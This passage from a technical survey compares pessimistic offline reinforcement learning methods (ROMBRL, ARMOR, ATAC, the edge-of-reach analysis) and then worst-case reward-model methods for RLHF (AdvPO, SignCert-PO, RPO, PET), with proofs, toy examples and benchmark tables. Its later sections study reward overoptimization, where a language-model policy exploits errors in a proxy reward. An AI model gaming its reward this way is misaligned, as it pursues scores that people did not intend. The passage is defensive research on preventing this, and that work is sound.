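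ROMBRL also restores the radius that RAMBO dropped, using an uncertainty set that limits the average KL divergence from the best-fitting model to ε. The weight on this limit rises when the model exceeds it and falls when the model is well within it, and the policy's update also accounts for that adjustment. Convergence requires the model to learn much faster than the weight, and the weight much faster than the policy. The convergence theorem that Chen and colleagues cite applies to smooth games in which learning starts near a local equilibrium, and their practical algorithm approximates the second derivatives.

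They tested the policies after adding random noise to the simulator, with a standard deviation of 5% of each change in state. Over the twelve MuJoCo datasets, ROMBRL averaged 77.7, MOBILE 70.7 and RAMBO 55.8. On the nine datasets without random data, they also compared scores with and without noise:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
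| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL is clearly more robust to noise, but MOBILE's penalty still does slightly better in the ordinary simulator. RAMBO's drop in score with noise is less general than its average suggests, since it scored 13.7 and 19.5 on two walker datasets but averaged about 80 on the other seven datasets. The noiseless scores for the rival methods also come from a public repository, not from the same runs.

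On three simulated fusion reactor control tasks, again with noise, ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL and 167.6 for RAMBO. RAMBO's results varied widely over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 91.6.

Chen and colleagues compared three update rules on the walker's medium dataset to find out which change mattered. Alternating updates gave the lowest return. Return rose only a little when the policy anticipated the model's response but the constraint weight stayed fixed. Most of the improvement came when the weight could also adjust and the policy anticipated that adjustment. This result, from one dataset, suggests that fixing the constraint weight hurts RAMBO's performance more than alternating updates does.

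ROMBRL's main theorem, like RAMBO's guarantee, assumes that the true environment lies in the set. Chen and colleagues derive a radius that should ensure this for bell-curve models. It is proportional to the number of distinct state-action pairs divided by the number of transitions, and the derivation assumes many transitions for each pair. In continuous tasks like these, almost every pair occurs only once, so the ratio stays close to 1 and the radius doesn't shrink as data accumulate. In practice they tune ε, and they find that it should match the expected size of the disturbance.

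In a footnote, Chen and colleagues also call two of Uehara and Sun's lemmas incorrect, without explaining the error there. The lemmas belong to a related method, CPPO-LR, whose set includes any model that makes the data almost as probable as the best-fitting model does. RAMBO's theorem concerns the set defined by total variation distance. For a finite number of candidate models, Uehara and Sun's proof for that set uses neither lemma. It uses a standard bound on the best-fitting model's error and a concentration inequality, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

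RAMBO's actual loss, however, uses log-likelihood instead of total variation, so it resembles CPPO-LR more closely. One of the disputed lemmas is used to show that CPPO-LR's set contains the true environment, which is easy to prove directly when there are finitely many candidates. The ratio of the probability a candidate assigns to the recorded outcomes to the probability the true environment assigns to them is at most 1 on average. By Markov's inequality, it therefore exceeds |𝓕|/δ with probability at most δ/|𝓕|. A union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's ratio exceeds |𝓕|/δ, so a suitable radius keeps the true environment in the set. The proof is harder for infinite families such as neural networks, and the objection would matter there if it is right.

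### What uncertainty penalties respond to

RAMBO's case against explicit uncertainty estimates depends on how well those estimates track the model's actual errors. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared the common uncertainty measures. Like Yu and colleagues, they note that the penalties used in practice are heuristics rather than the distance the theory calls for. Rigter and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that such estimates can be unreliable.

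Sims and colleagues tested whether errors in the dynamics are the main problem by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. MOBILE's score fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on the hopper's medium data and from 115.2 to 7.7 on the walker's medium-expert data, whereas it should have risen if model error were the only problem. Its score fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets, although the cheetah was largely unaffected. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty and the penalty is zero, so the result also applies to MOPO and every other method that differs from MOBILE only in its dynamics penalty.

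The cause is the short rollouts. Some states can be reached from the recorded ones in exactly k steps, but not in fewer under any policy. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. A rollout can end in one but never continue from it, so when the critic's update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), an edge-of-reach state appears only as s′. The critic uses its value to update other values but never corrects it. If the critic overestimates that value, the policy learns to move towards the state, the overestimate spreads to earlier states, and the values grow without limit.

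They confirmed this in a small task in which a point moves around a plane, using the true dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The critic's values exploded and the policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they supplied correct values only at edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

On the robot benchmark, model error is too small to explain the explosion in the critic's values. On the walker's medium-expert data, the unpenalised procedure drove these values above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the learned model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the real simulator's.

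Dynamics penalties seem to help partly by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the model's uncertainty is also high. Sims and colleagues trained several critics and measured their disagreement, which is large at edge-of-reach states. Its correlation with MOPO's penalty was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. Their own method, RAVL, drops the dynamics penalty and uses the lowest value among the critics. Its scores on the twelve MuJoCo datasets add up to 927.2, and it keeps working with the true dynamics. (This brings an ensemble back into the defence, now for values, and with it the risk that all the critics overrate the same state.)

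RAMBO uses rollouts of two or five steps, so it can have the same problem. Sims and colleagues include it among the methods that don't address edge-of-reach states, though they didn't run it with the true dynamics. Its adversarial updates may offer some protection. They make outcomes less likely when the critic rates them higher than expected, so the model should predict fewer transitions into an overrated state. But this works only where the data don't determine the transition, and it doesn't correct the critic's value for the state. If the learned model were replaced with the true dynamics and held fixed, the updates would have nothing to change, and RAMBO would be as vulnerable to the problem as the penalty methods.

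Rigter and colleagues' results give some evidence that the protection is incomplete. The measure they use to choose settings offline, the critic's average value plus its variance, is around two thousand or less in stable MuJoCo runs. It passed a million, or the critic diverged, on three of the twelve datasets with adversarial updates, at either rollout length, and on two without them. On the walker's medium-replay data, the measure was 259 for the run without adversarial updates, which scored 85.0. It was 4.3 million and 23 million for the runs with them, which scored 62.1 and 6.7. The adversarial updates may have caused some of this instability, since too large a λ can drive the critic's values far below zero. Either way, training the model against the policy did not reliably keep the critic stable, and both the policy and the adversarial updates depend on the critic's values.

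## Optimising against the worst case relative to a reference policy: ARMOR

RAMBO looks for the policy with the best worst case, but that policy may still do worse than one already in use. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out that most systems worth improving already run on some policy, such as an engineered driving rule or a diagnostic heuristic, and that a worse replacement may be unacceptable. If the dataset doesn't cover what the existing policy does, an ordinary pessimistic method scores it by its worst case and may discard it. Their method, ARMOR, takes the existing policy as a reference and is pessimistic about how much the new policy improves on it.

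### Pessimism about a difference

As before, J(π, T) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns in an environment model T. ARMOR's objective is

π̂ = the π that maximises [ the minimum of J(π, T) − J(π_ref, T) over all T in M ]

The uncertainty set M contains every candidate model whose fitting loss is within α of the lowest loss of any candidate. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded next state plus a scaled squared error in the predicted reward, summed over the recorded transitions.

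Both totals come from the same model, so a model that predicts low rewards everywhere lowers both and leaves their difference unchanged. The worst case is therefore a model in which the policy does badly and the reference does well. This pessimism is relative, whereas RAMBO's is absolute.

The guarantee has a very short proof. Let D(π) be the minimum in the brackets. If the real environment T* is in M, then D(π) can't exceed the real difference, J(π, T*) − J(π_ref, T*). For the reference itself, D is exactly zero, because its difference from itself is zero in every model. If the reference is among the policies that training can choose from, the maximiser π̂ must therefore have D(π̂) ≥ 0, and so

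J(π̂, T*) ≥ J(π_ref, T*)

The floor holds without any data coverage, even of the reference policy. α does not need fine tuning either. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a constant times log(|M₀|/δ) is large enough with probability 1 − δ, where |M₀| is the number of candidate models. Any larger α also works, though it admits more models, which may reduce the gain. They call this robust policy improvement, meaning that the floor holds over a range of settings known in advance. This is useful offline, where settings cannot be tested in the real environment. RAMBO's maze score nearly halved when its settings had to be chosen without such tests.

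Relative pessimism comes from ATAC, a method without an environment model that Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. ATAC's adversary is a critic trained to rate the policy's actions as far below the recorded ones as it can while staying roughly consistent with the recorded transitions. The critic compares the policy only with the recorded actions, so ATAC's performance floor is that of the policy that collected the data. ARMOR can simulate any reference policy inside its model, including one that played no part in collecting the data.

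ATAC also contains the cleanest test of whether the subtraction helps. Cheng and colleagues replaced the difference with the policy's own value and kept the rest of the code. On nine MuJoCo datasets, the sum of the final scores fell from 792.4 to 651.4, even though they tuned the pessimism setting separately for each version. The medium-expert datasets for the cheetah and the hopper account for 120 of the 141 points lost. The version without the subtraction did better on three datasets from a simulated robot hand.

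### Five cells in a row

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the idea with five cells in a row. The agent starts in the middle and earns 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right end. The reference policy always goes right, but the data come from a policy that always goes left, so they don't cover the right side.

The calculation is easy with two admissible models that differ only in whether the reward at the right end is 1 or 0. The table counts each reward once, without discounting.

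| Policy | Right end pays 1 (true) | Right end pays 0 | Worst total | Worst difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Always right (reference) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute pessimism goes left, for a certain 0.1. Relative pessimism goes right, because going left might mean falling 0.9 behind the reference.

ARMOR copied the reference without learning that the right end is good. If the right end had given no reward, ARMOR would have copied the reference anyway and earned 0, even though the data included a reward of 0.1. The floor would still have held, because the reference would also have earned 0.

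To improve on a reference, a policy has to beat it in every admissible model. With these two models, ARMOR returns any mixture of left and right it is given as a reference, because going right more often earns less in one model and going left more often earns less in the other. Suppose instead that the reference moves back and forth between the middle cell and its neighbour and never reaches an end. It earns nothing in either model, so ARMOR switches to going left, which earns 0.1 more in both.

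### References that nothing can improve

Running ARMOR again with its first result π̂ as the new reference gives no further guaranteed improvement. A guaranteed gain would require a policy π that beats π̂ in every admissible model. Such a policy would also have a larger worst-case margin over the original reference, so the first run would have returned π instead of π̂.

Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, an earlier paper with only the theory, characterise all the references that have no guaranteed improvement. They are the policies that maximise

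the minimum of J(π, T) + ψ(T) over all T in some subset of M

where ψ attaches any fixed number to each model. Setting ψ to zero and using all of M gives absolute pessimism, so ARMOR can't promise to improve on an exact solution to RAMBO's problem. A subset with a single model gives the best policy for that model. This covers even the most optimistic policy, the one that is best in whichever admissible model promises the most reward.

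Suppose an engineer trains a policy on the best-fitting model without any pessimism, and the policy fully exploits that model's errors. If this policy is the reference, ARMOR can't guarantee any improvement on it, because it is optimal in an admissible model and, as far as the data show, the gains it finds there might be real. ARMOR can therefore protect a good reference from being replaced by a policy that exploits the model, but it can't be relied on to repair a reference that already does so.

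Xie and colleagues don't regard this as a defect. They argue that when the data leave the environment uncertain, "worst case" has several incompatible meanings, and choosing a reference means choosing one of them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey by two of ARMOR's designers, makes the same point about return and regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for whichever model is true. In the five-cell example, the two criteria favour different policies, and the data can't show which is better. Always going left gives the best worst-case return, while going right 90% of the time gives the smallest worst-case regret, at most 0.09 in either model.

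Another bound limits how far π̂ can fall short of any other policy π, but it does need coverage. It is proportional to √C(π) + √C(π_ref), where C measures how poorly the data cover a policy, much as in the guarantee behind RAMBO. If the data don't cover the reference policy, this bound may be vacuous, leaving only the floor.

### One model, a fast adversary and a slow policy

Like RAMBO, the practical version of ARMOR only approximates its game. It uses one neural network as the environment model, where RAMBO and MOPO use an ensemble. Bhardwaj and colleagues see this as a way to use large world models, since training several of those would cost too much. Alongside the model are two critics, each a function f(s, a). The model and the critics together form the adversary, and their training reduces

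average of [ f(s, π(s)) − f(s, π_ref(s)) ] + β · ( Bellman error + λ · data-fitting loss )

The difference in the first term pushes the critics to rate the policy's actions below the reference's. The Bellman error is the squared gap between f(s, a) and r + γf(s′, π(s′)), where the model predicts r and s′. This error makes the model adversarial because, when a critic gives an action a lower value than the predicted outcome justifies, training can reduce the gap by raising the value or by making the predicted outcome worse. On recorded transitions, the data-fitting loss keeps the predictions close to the data.

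The policy then takes a step that raises the first term according to one of the critics. The policy's learning rate is a thousand times smaller than the adversary's. Cheng and colleagues introduced this imbalance in ATAC so that the adversary would come close to the worst case for the current policy before the policy changed again.

ARMOR generates states for this training by simulating both the policy and the reference from recorded states for up to a full episode. Simulations that long should largely avoid the edge-of-reach states that Sims and colleagues found, but they let prediction errors build up.

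When λ is set to zero, the most pessimistic setting, the model no longer has to match the data. The adversary can then choose transitions that justify any critic and make any departure from the reference look bad, so the best response is to copy the reference, which is imitation learning. On expert data for the hopper, walker and cheetah, with a reference cloned from the data, this version scored 111.6, 108.1 and 93.9, compared with 111.7, 108.5 and 94.7 for plain imitation. Too much pessimism therefore returns ARMOR to a known policy, whereas it can make an absolute method's policy arbitrarily cautious.

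### Scores on the standard datasets

ARMOR can also run when no reference policy is given. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a network to imitate the recorded actions, used it as the reference, and started the policy as a copy of it. They then trained for a million steps on each dataset. The scores for RAMBO and ATAC in the table come from those methods' own papers.

| Dataset | ARMOR | ARMOR, model not adversarial | RAMBO | ATAC |
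|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 101.4 | 100.4 | 92.8 | 85.6 |
| Walker, medium | 90.7 | 91.0 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
| Cheetah, medium | 54.2 | 56.3 | 77.6 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 97.1 | 82.7 | 96.6 | 102.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 85.6 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah, medium-replay | 50.5 | 49.5 | 68.9 | 48.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 103.4 | 100.1 | 83.3 | 111.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 112.2 | 110.5 | 68.3 | 114.2 |
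| Cheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Total | 788.6 | 762.3 | 753.1 | 792.4 |

RAMBO is clearly better on the cheetah's medium and medium-replay data, by 23 and 18 points. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that those datasets may need RAMBO's much larger computing budget. ARMOR's higher scores on the hopper's and walker's medium-expert data offset RAMBO's lead.

ATAC's total is slightly higher than ARMOR's, so an environment model brings no obvious benefit when the reference is a copy of the recorded behaviour.

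The version without an adversarial model omits the step where the Bellman error changes the model's predictions. It loses only 26 points in total, nearly 22 of them on the hopper and walker medium-replay datasets. Bhardwaj and colleagues had expected that it could do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. They conjecture that the critics, which were still adversarial, supplied enough pessimism by themselves. The critics therefore probably provided most of the protection on these tasks.

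### Testing the floor

To test the floor itself, the team needed a reference that the data don't cover. They cloned one from expert data and ran ARMOR on 14 datasets of lower or different quality: the six medium and medium-replay sets above, and eight sets of human or partly human demonstrations for a simulated robot hand. The policy's action was the reference's action plus a learned correction, so the policy matches the reference when the correction is zero.

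Over a range of β values, the policy was at least as good as the reference on all 14 datasets. On 12 of them, the reference was strictly better than what ARMOR had learned from the data alone. The policy was strictly better than the reference on five.

"No worse" here means that the confidence intervals overlapped. A small drop could pass that test if scores varied enough between runs, and so could a policy whose correction never moved far from zero. (Five strict improvements is a respectable number all the same, because a near-expert reference leaves little room for any.)

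The floor also depended on where training started, which is not part of the theorem. When the policy began as a network trained to imitate the reference on the dataset's states, rather than as a correction to the reference, the floor held on the hopper, walker and hammer tasks, but on others the policy could end up far below the reference. The proof requires the reference to be among the available policies, but in practice gradient descent must also be able to reach it. However, using the correction in the standard comparison above reduced the total from 788.6 to 601.9.

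ATAC's results show that the floor can fail badly when the reference isn't available. On all eight human and partly human datasets, ATAC scored below the behaviour in the data. On the ball-moving task with human demonstrations, the recorded behaviour scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the human demonstrators reacted to more than the current state, which ATAC's policies can't do.

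A floor's usefulness also depends on the quality of the reference. With a random reference that scored 1.2, ARMOR reached at most 40.8 on the hopper's medium data over ten settings of β, compared with 101.4 with the cloned reference. On the walker, the corresponding scores were 23.6 and 90.7. Part of the gap may come from the form of the policy, but the theory also predicts a gap, since a random reference visits states that the data don't cover. The runs with the random reference would still count as successes if judged only by the floor.

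### When the adversary is too weak

Bhardwaj and colleagues state that the floor breaks if the adversary is "far from solving the inner minimization", that is, if the model it finds is much milder than the worst one. The size of the break follows from the earlier proof. As with RAMBO, let g(π) be the amount by which the search misses the true minimum, so that training maximises D(π) + g(π). At the reference, the margin is zero in every model, so even a poor search reports it correctly and g(π_ref) = 0. It follows that

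J(π̂, T*) ≥ J(π_ref, T*) − g(π̂)

The floor drops by g(π̂). Training again favours policies with a large g, which here are policies that move away from the reference in directions the adversary has not yet learned to counter.

In the five-cell example, suppose the adversary has found only the model in which the right end gives no reward. Under that model, going left beats the reference by 0.1, so the policy goes left and actually does 0.9 worse than the reference. The mistake comes from underestimating the reward at the right end. Protecting the reference requires searching for models in which the reference does well, and a method that only makes unfamiliar outcomes look bad, as RAMBO does, won't find them.

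Updating the policy slowly gives the adversary time to catch up, but this doesn't help if gradient descent has settled on a model that isn't the worst. Jiang and Xie note that such minimax problems can be difficult to tune with deep networks. ATAC's scores at different points in training are another reason for caution. On the hopper's medium data, the best of nine checkpoints scored 102.8 and the last one 85.6. On human demonstrations of spinning a pen, the scores were 79.3 and 53.1. Picking the best of nine biases the first score upward, and the two scores in each pair may use different values of β, so this doesn't prove a decline. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the last policy in a run.

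All of ARMOR's reported scores in the standard comparison were measured after a million steps. In the exact game, no amount of optimisation can make the policy perform worse than the reference, which rules out this kind of exploitation. The experiments support this only for training runs of the length tested that start in the right place.

### Relative pessimism with learned rewards

ARMOR's datasets include a reward for every step. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the relative objective to data in which people only compare pairs of recorded trajectories. Their method, APPO, first fits a reward function r̂ to the comparisons. The adversary then looks for another reward function r that minimises

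V_r(π) − V_r(μ) + λ · average of | gap in r − gap in r̂ |

where V_r is a policy's expected total under r, μ is the policy that collected the data, and each gap is the difference in total reward between two recorded trajectories. The policy is trained to raise V_r(π) − V_r(μ) in return.

The subtraction is particularly suited to preferences, because comparisons only give information about differences between rewards. Adding a constant to every trajectory's reward leaves the expression above unchanged. Without the subtraction, the adversary could lower the policy's value by shifting every reward down, whether or not the policy had exploited an error.

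Earlier methods with guarantees for this setting had to search explicitly over all the reward functions that fit the data, which is impractical with neural networks. Kang and Oh avoid that search and still prove how much data APPO needs to come close to the best policy, if the recorded trajectories cover what that policy does. On simulated control tasks, APPO performed about as well as the best existing methods. This shows that relative pessimism can work with learned rewards, but not that it prevents more exploitation than the alternatives. If the people making the comparisons consistently favour something bad, every reward function that closely fits their choices will favour it too, and subtracting a reference policy's reward will not change that, whichever policy is used.

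## Worst-case reward models for training language models

Training a language model on preferences involves no environment to simulate, so a worst-case method only has to search over reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) restricts this search to a set simple enough that the worst case has an exact formula. Its method, AdvPO, therefore avoids relying on an adversary that may be too weak to find the worst case, a problem that can break the guarantees of RAMBO and ARMOR. AdvPO still requires the true reward to lie in the set.

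### An uncertainty estimate from a single reward model

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer. The language model turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of numbers, the last-layer embedding e(x, y). The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is φ·e(x, y), where φ is the list of weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining on large amounts of text makes the embedding broadly useful, whereas φ depends entirely on the preference data. They therefore trust the embedding and treat φ as uncertain.

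AdvPO summarises the embeddings in the preference data in a matrix:

M = λI + Σ e(x, y) e(x, y)ᵀ

The sum runs over both responses in every recorded pair, and λI is a constant on the diagonal that keeps M invertible. (M no longer stands for an uncertainty set here.) M is large in directions where many recorded embeddings have large values. The uncertainty of a new response is

u(x, y) = B √( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) )

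where a larger B means more caution. This is small for embeddings like those in the data and large for unfamiliar ones. Engineers can calculate M⁻¹ once, before training, so the estimate is cheap and needs no ensemble.

Unlike an ensemble's spread, the embedding estimate can catch an error that all the reward models share, if the response has an unfamiliar embedding. Afrin and Shihab's impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers formulas that use only the scores, and an embedding contains more information than a score. The estimate still misses biases in the preference data, because the responses involved have familiar embeddings.

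### The worst plausible weights

The adversary may replace φ with any φ′ in the ellipsoid (φ′ − φ)ᵀM(φ′ − φ) ≤ B², which is narrow in directions with a lot of data and wide elsewhere. AdvPO trains the policy to maximise its average score minus that of a set of reference responses, both computed with the φ′ that minimises this difference, so its pessimism is relative, as in ARMOR. The references can be any acceptable answers, such as the ones annotators preferred. AdvPO can also include an ordinary KL penalty.

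Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the references. The adversary then minimises φ′·g. Write φ′ = φ + d, where dᵀMd ≤ B². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d·g can't be lower than −B√(gᵀM⁻¹g), and it reaches that value at d = −B M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g). The worst-case value is therefore

φ·g − B √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which subtracts e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g/λ* from the score of each response, with λ* = √(gᵀM⁻¹g)/B. Averaging over the policy's responses and subtracting the same average for the references gives gᵀM⁻¹g/λ*, which equals the penalty above. (They write b for this radius and B for its square, which they tuned over 1, 5, 10 and 15.)

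The effect appears in two dimensions, for example when M = diag(100, 1), φ = (1, 1) and B = 2. With this M, the data contain much more of the first feature than of the second.

| Average shift g | Learned score φ·g | Penalty | Worst-case value | Worst weights φ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | (0.8, 1) |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 | (1, −1) |

Ordinary policy optimization would favor the second shift, but AdvPO favors the first because a reward model that penalizes the second feature is still consistent with the data.

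In this formula, doubling g doubles both the score and the penalty, so a shift of (10, 0) is worth 8. The penalty therefore determines which directions are worth taking but not how far the policy should go. If the score stops being accurate far along a favoured direction, only a KL penalty or the limited range of real embeddings restrains the policy.

### A penalty on the average or on each response

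Most uncertainty penalties apply to each response separately. AdvPO instead penalises the average across responses, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties. If half of the policy's responses shift by (0, 1.5) and the other half by (0, −1.5), the average shift is zero and AdvPO subtracts nothing, whereas separate penalties subtract 3 from every response. The separate penalties combine two worst cases that can't both be true, because the model overrates the first half only if the true second weight is below 1, and the second half only if that weight is above 1. In either case, the errors cancel in the average.

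The average penalty gives a tighter bound that is still valid if the true weights are in the ellipsoid. But it protects only the average, so the policy may do much worse than the references on some prompts if it does better on others. The proof also doesn't show that a less cautious objective produces a better policy.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite choice in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that a single worst case for all responses can't distinguish responses with reliable scores from those with fragile ones. Its correction varies between responses only with how far each embedding points in one shared direction.

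Their method, SignCert-PO, starts from an algorithm in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage A is its score minus the group's average score, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to φ that would flip the sign of A:

Δ = |A| / ‖e − ē‖

where ē is the group's average embedding. They multiply each update by 1 − ε/Δ, which weakens updates with a fragile sign and reverses those with Δ below ε. This doesn't require M, so it also works with a reward model whose training data are unavailable.

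### AdvPO in practice

Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward model. They used Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. They flipped 30% of the gold model's labels and set the KL penalty to zero. Over 1,500 steps, the gold reward under ordinary PPO rose and then fell on both datasets, while under AdvPO it stayed high. The embedding-based uncertainty estimate grew with the gap between proxy and gold reward. On the summaries, the spread among the rewards from three 3-billion-parameter models did not grow steadily with that gap.

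They then trained on real human preferences, with a KL penalty, and compared the resulting policies in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two judgements conflicted or it returned a tie. The comparisons used 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
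| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| The same estimate, penalising each response | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses the references. The comparison with that version of PPO is the best test of the pessimism itself, and AdvPO's lead over it is a little under two standard errors in both datasets. The results also don't support the argument for penalising the average rather than each response. On summaries, AdvPO without references lost to full AdvPO by 57 points, as much as plain PPO did, while the version that penalised each response lost by only 37. Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between AdvPO without references and the per-response version.

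Ono and colleagues retested AdvPO on TL;DR with newer models. They measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one. They also tuned every method on that measure, which an engineer couldn't do without a gold model.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% |
| No protection | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% |
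| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% |

AdvPO helped a great deal where unprotected training went badly, but on Qwen2.5 1.5B it lowered the result by almost nine points, presumably because the penalty also limited real improvements. Its training steps took about 50% longer. SignCert-PO did better than AdvPO in every column and added almost no time. BSPO, which also changes how the reward model is trained, had the best result on Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 78.3%. On general instructions, unprotected training reduced the same model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%. AdvPO kept it at 36.0%, and SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%.

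SignCert-PO only delays exploitation and still needs a KL penalty. On Pythia 1B, it avoided the collapse in gold reward with a KL coefficient of 0.01, but with 0.001 the gold reward collapsed whether or not SignCert-PO was used.

### An adversary that reduces to a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary change the whole reward model, but make it pay for fitting the preference data badly. Their policy maximises

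the minimum over r of [ η · average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β · KL ) + L(r) ]

Here y comes from the policy and y₀ from a baseline policy, L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the recorded preferences, and η sets the amount of pessimism. Three steps remove the adversary altogether:

1. Swap the order, so that r minimises the objective after the policy has maximised it. This leaves the solution unchanged if the set of reward models satisfies a convexity condition.
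2. For any fixed r, the best policy is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Solve that equation for r, which gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The terms in Z cancel.

Apart from a constant, what remains is a loss for the policy alone:

loss(π) = L(β log(π/π₀)) − ηβ · average of log π(y₀|x)

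The first term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The second is the ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

They illustrate the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, whose true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has probability zero, so a policy can minimise it while giving half its probability to c, the worst response. The supervised term favours a, so adding it moves all the probability to a.

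The guarantee for the original maximin problem, like RAMBO's, requires that the true reward model be among the candidates and that the data cover the comparison policy. With N preference comparisons, the bound on the learned policy's shortfall from that policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it also contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 3, 60,000 comparisons and a coverage coefficient of 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall once the logarithm that measures the number of candidate models passes about 2. That logarithm is far larger for neural networks. The convexity condition holds for linear reward models but need not hold for a neural network of fixed size.

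Liu and colleagues' direct evidence about overoptimisation is that DPO makes the preferred responses less probable during training and that RPO reduces this decline. But RPO includes a term that directly raises those probabilities, so it would reduce the decline whether or not it improved the answers. For two models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO on 56% and 54% of 150 test prompts, both less than two standard errors from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% with DPO to 23.3% with RPO for one model, and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

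### Training a reward model to distrust its own favourites

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) keeps an explicit reward model and makes it pessimistic before the policy is optimised. At each step of the method, PET, the current reward model selects its highest-scoring response from 64 generated by a base policy. Training then lowers that response's score relative to a reference response, while a second term keeps the model's predictions close to the recorded preferences. High scores that the preferences do not support therefore fall. The reward model is fixed before PPO trains the policy on it.

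They tested PET on TL;DR with 1-billion-parameter models, using a larger language model to compare each summary with a human-written one:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% at 9.2 nats | 7.2% at 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% at 11.6 nats | 40.8% at 114.0 nats |

The rise from 7.2% to 40.8% is the clearest evidence here that adversarial training can protect a reward model from a policy with no KL penalty. The gain is small in practice, since an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%. RPO scored 34.0% and DPO 38.8% in the same setup, so RPO's advantage over DPO did not hold there. PET did better on film reviews, where the policy had to write positive continuations and the judge had also labelled the training data. PET scored 98.3%, against 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

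PET's theorem covers only policies that choose the best of n responses. With n = 64, such a policy has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from its base policy, whereas the PPO policy reached 114. The theorem doesn't explain why the reward model still worked at that distance, and the PPO result comes from a single point at the end of training.

Holding the reward model fixed also loses part of the maximin solution. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the policy can choose either shift. The weights in the ellipsoid that minimise its best available score are about (0.805, 0.537), and they give both shifts a score of 0.805. Training on those weights therefore does not steer the policy away from the second shift, even though that shift's worst-case value is −1.5. Liu and colleagues need their KL term, which PET drops, because it leaves only one best policy for the chosen reward model, and that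 policy also solves the maximin problem.

### When good and bad responses share an embedding

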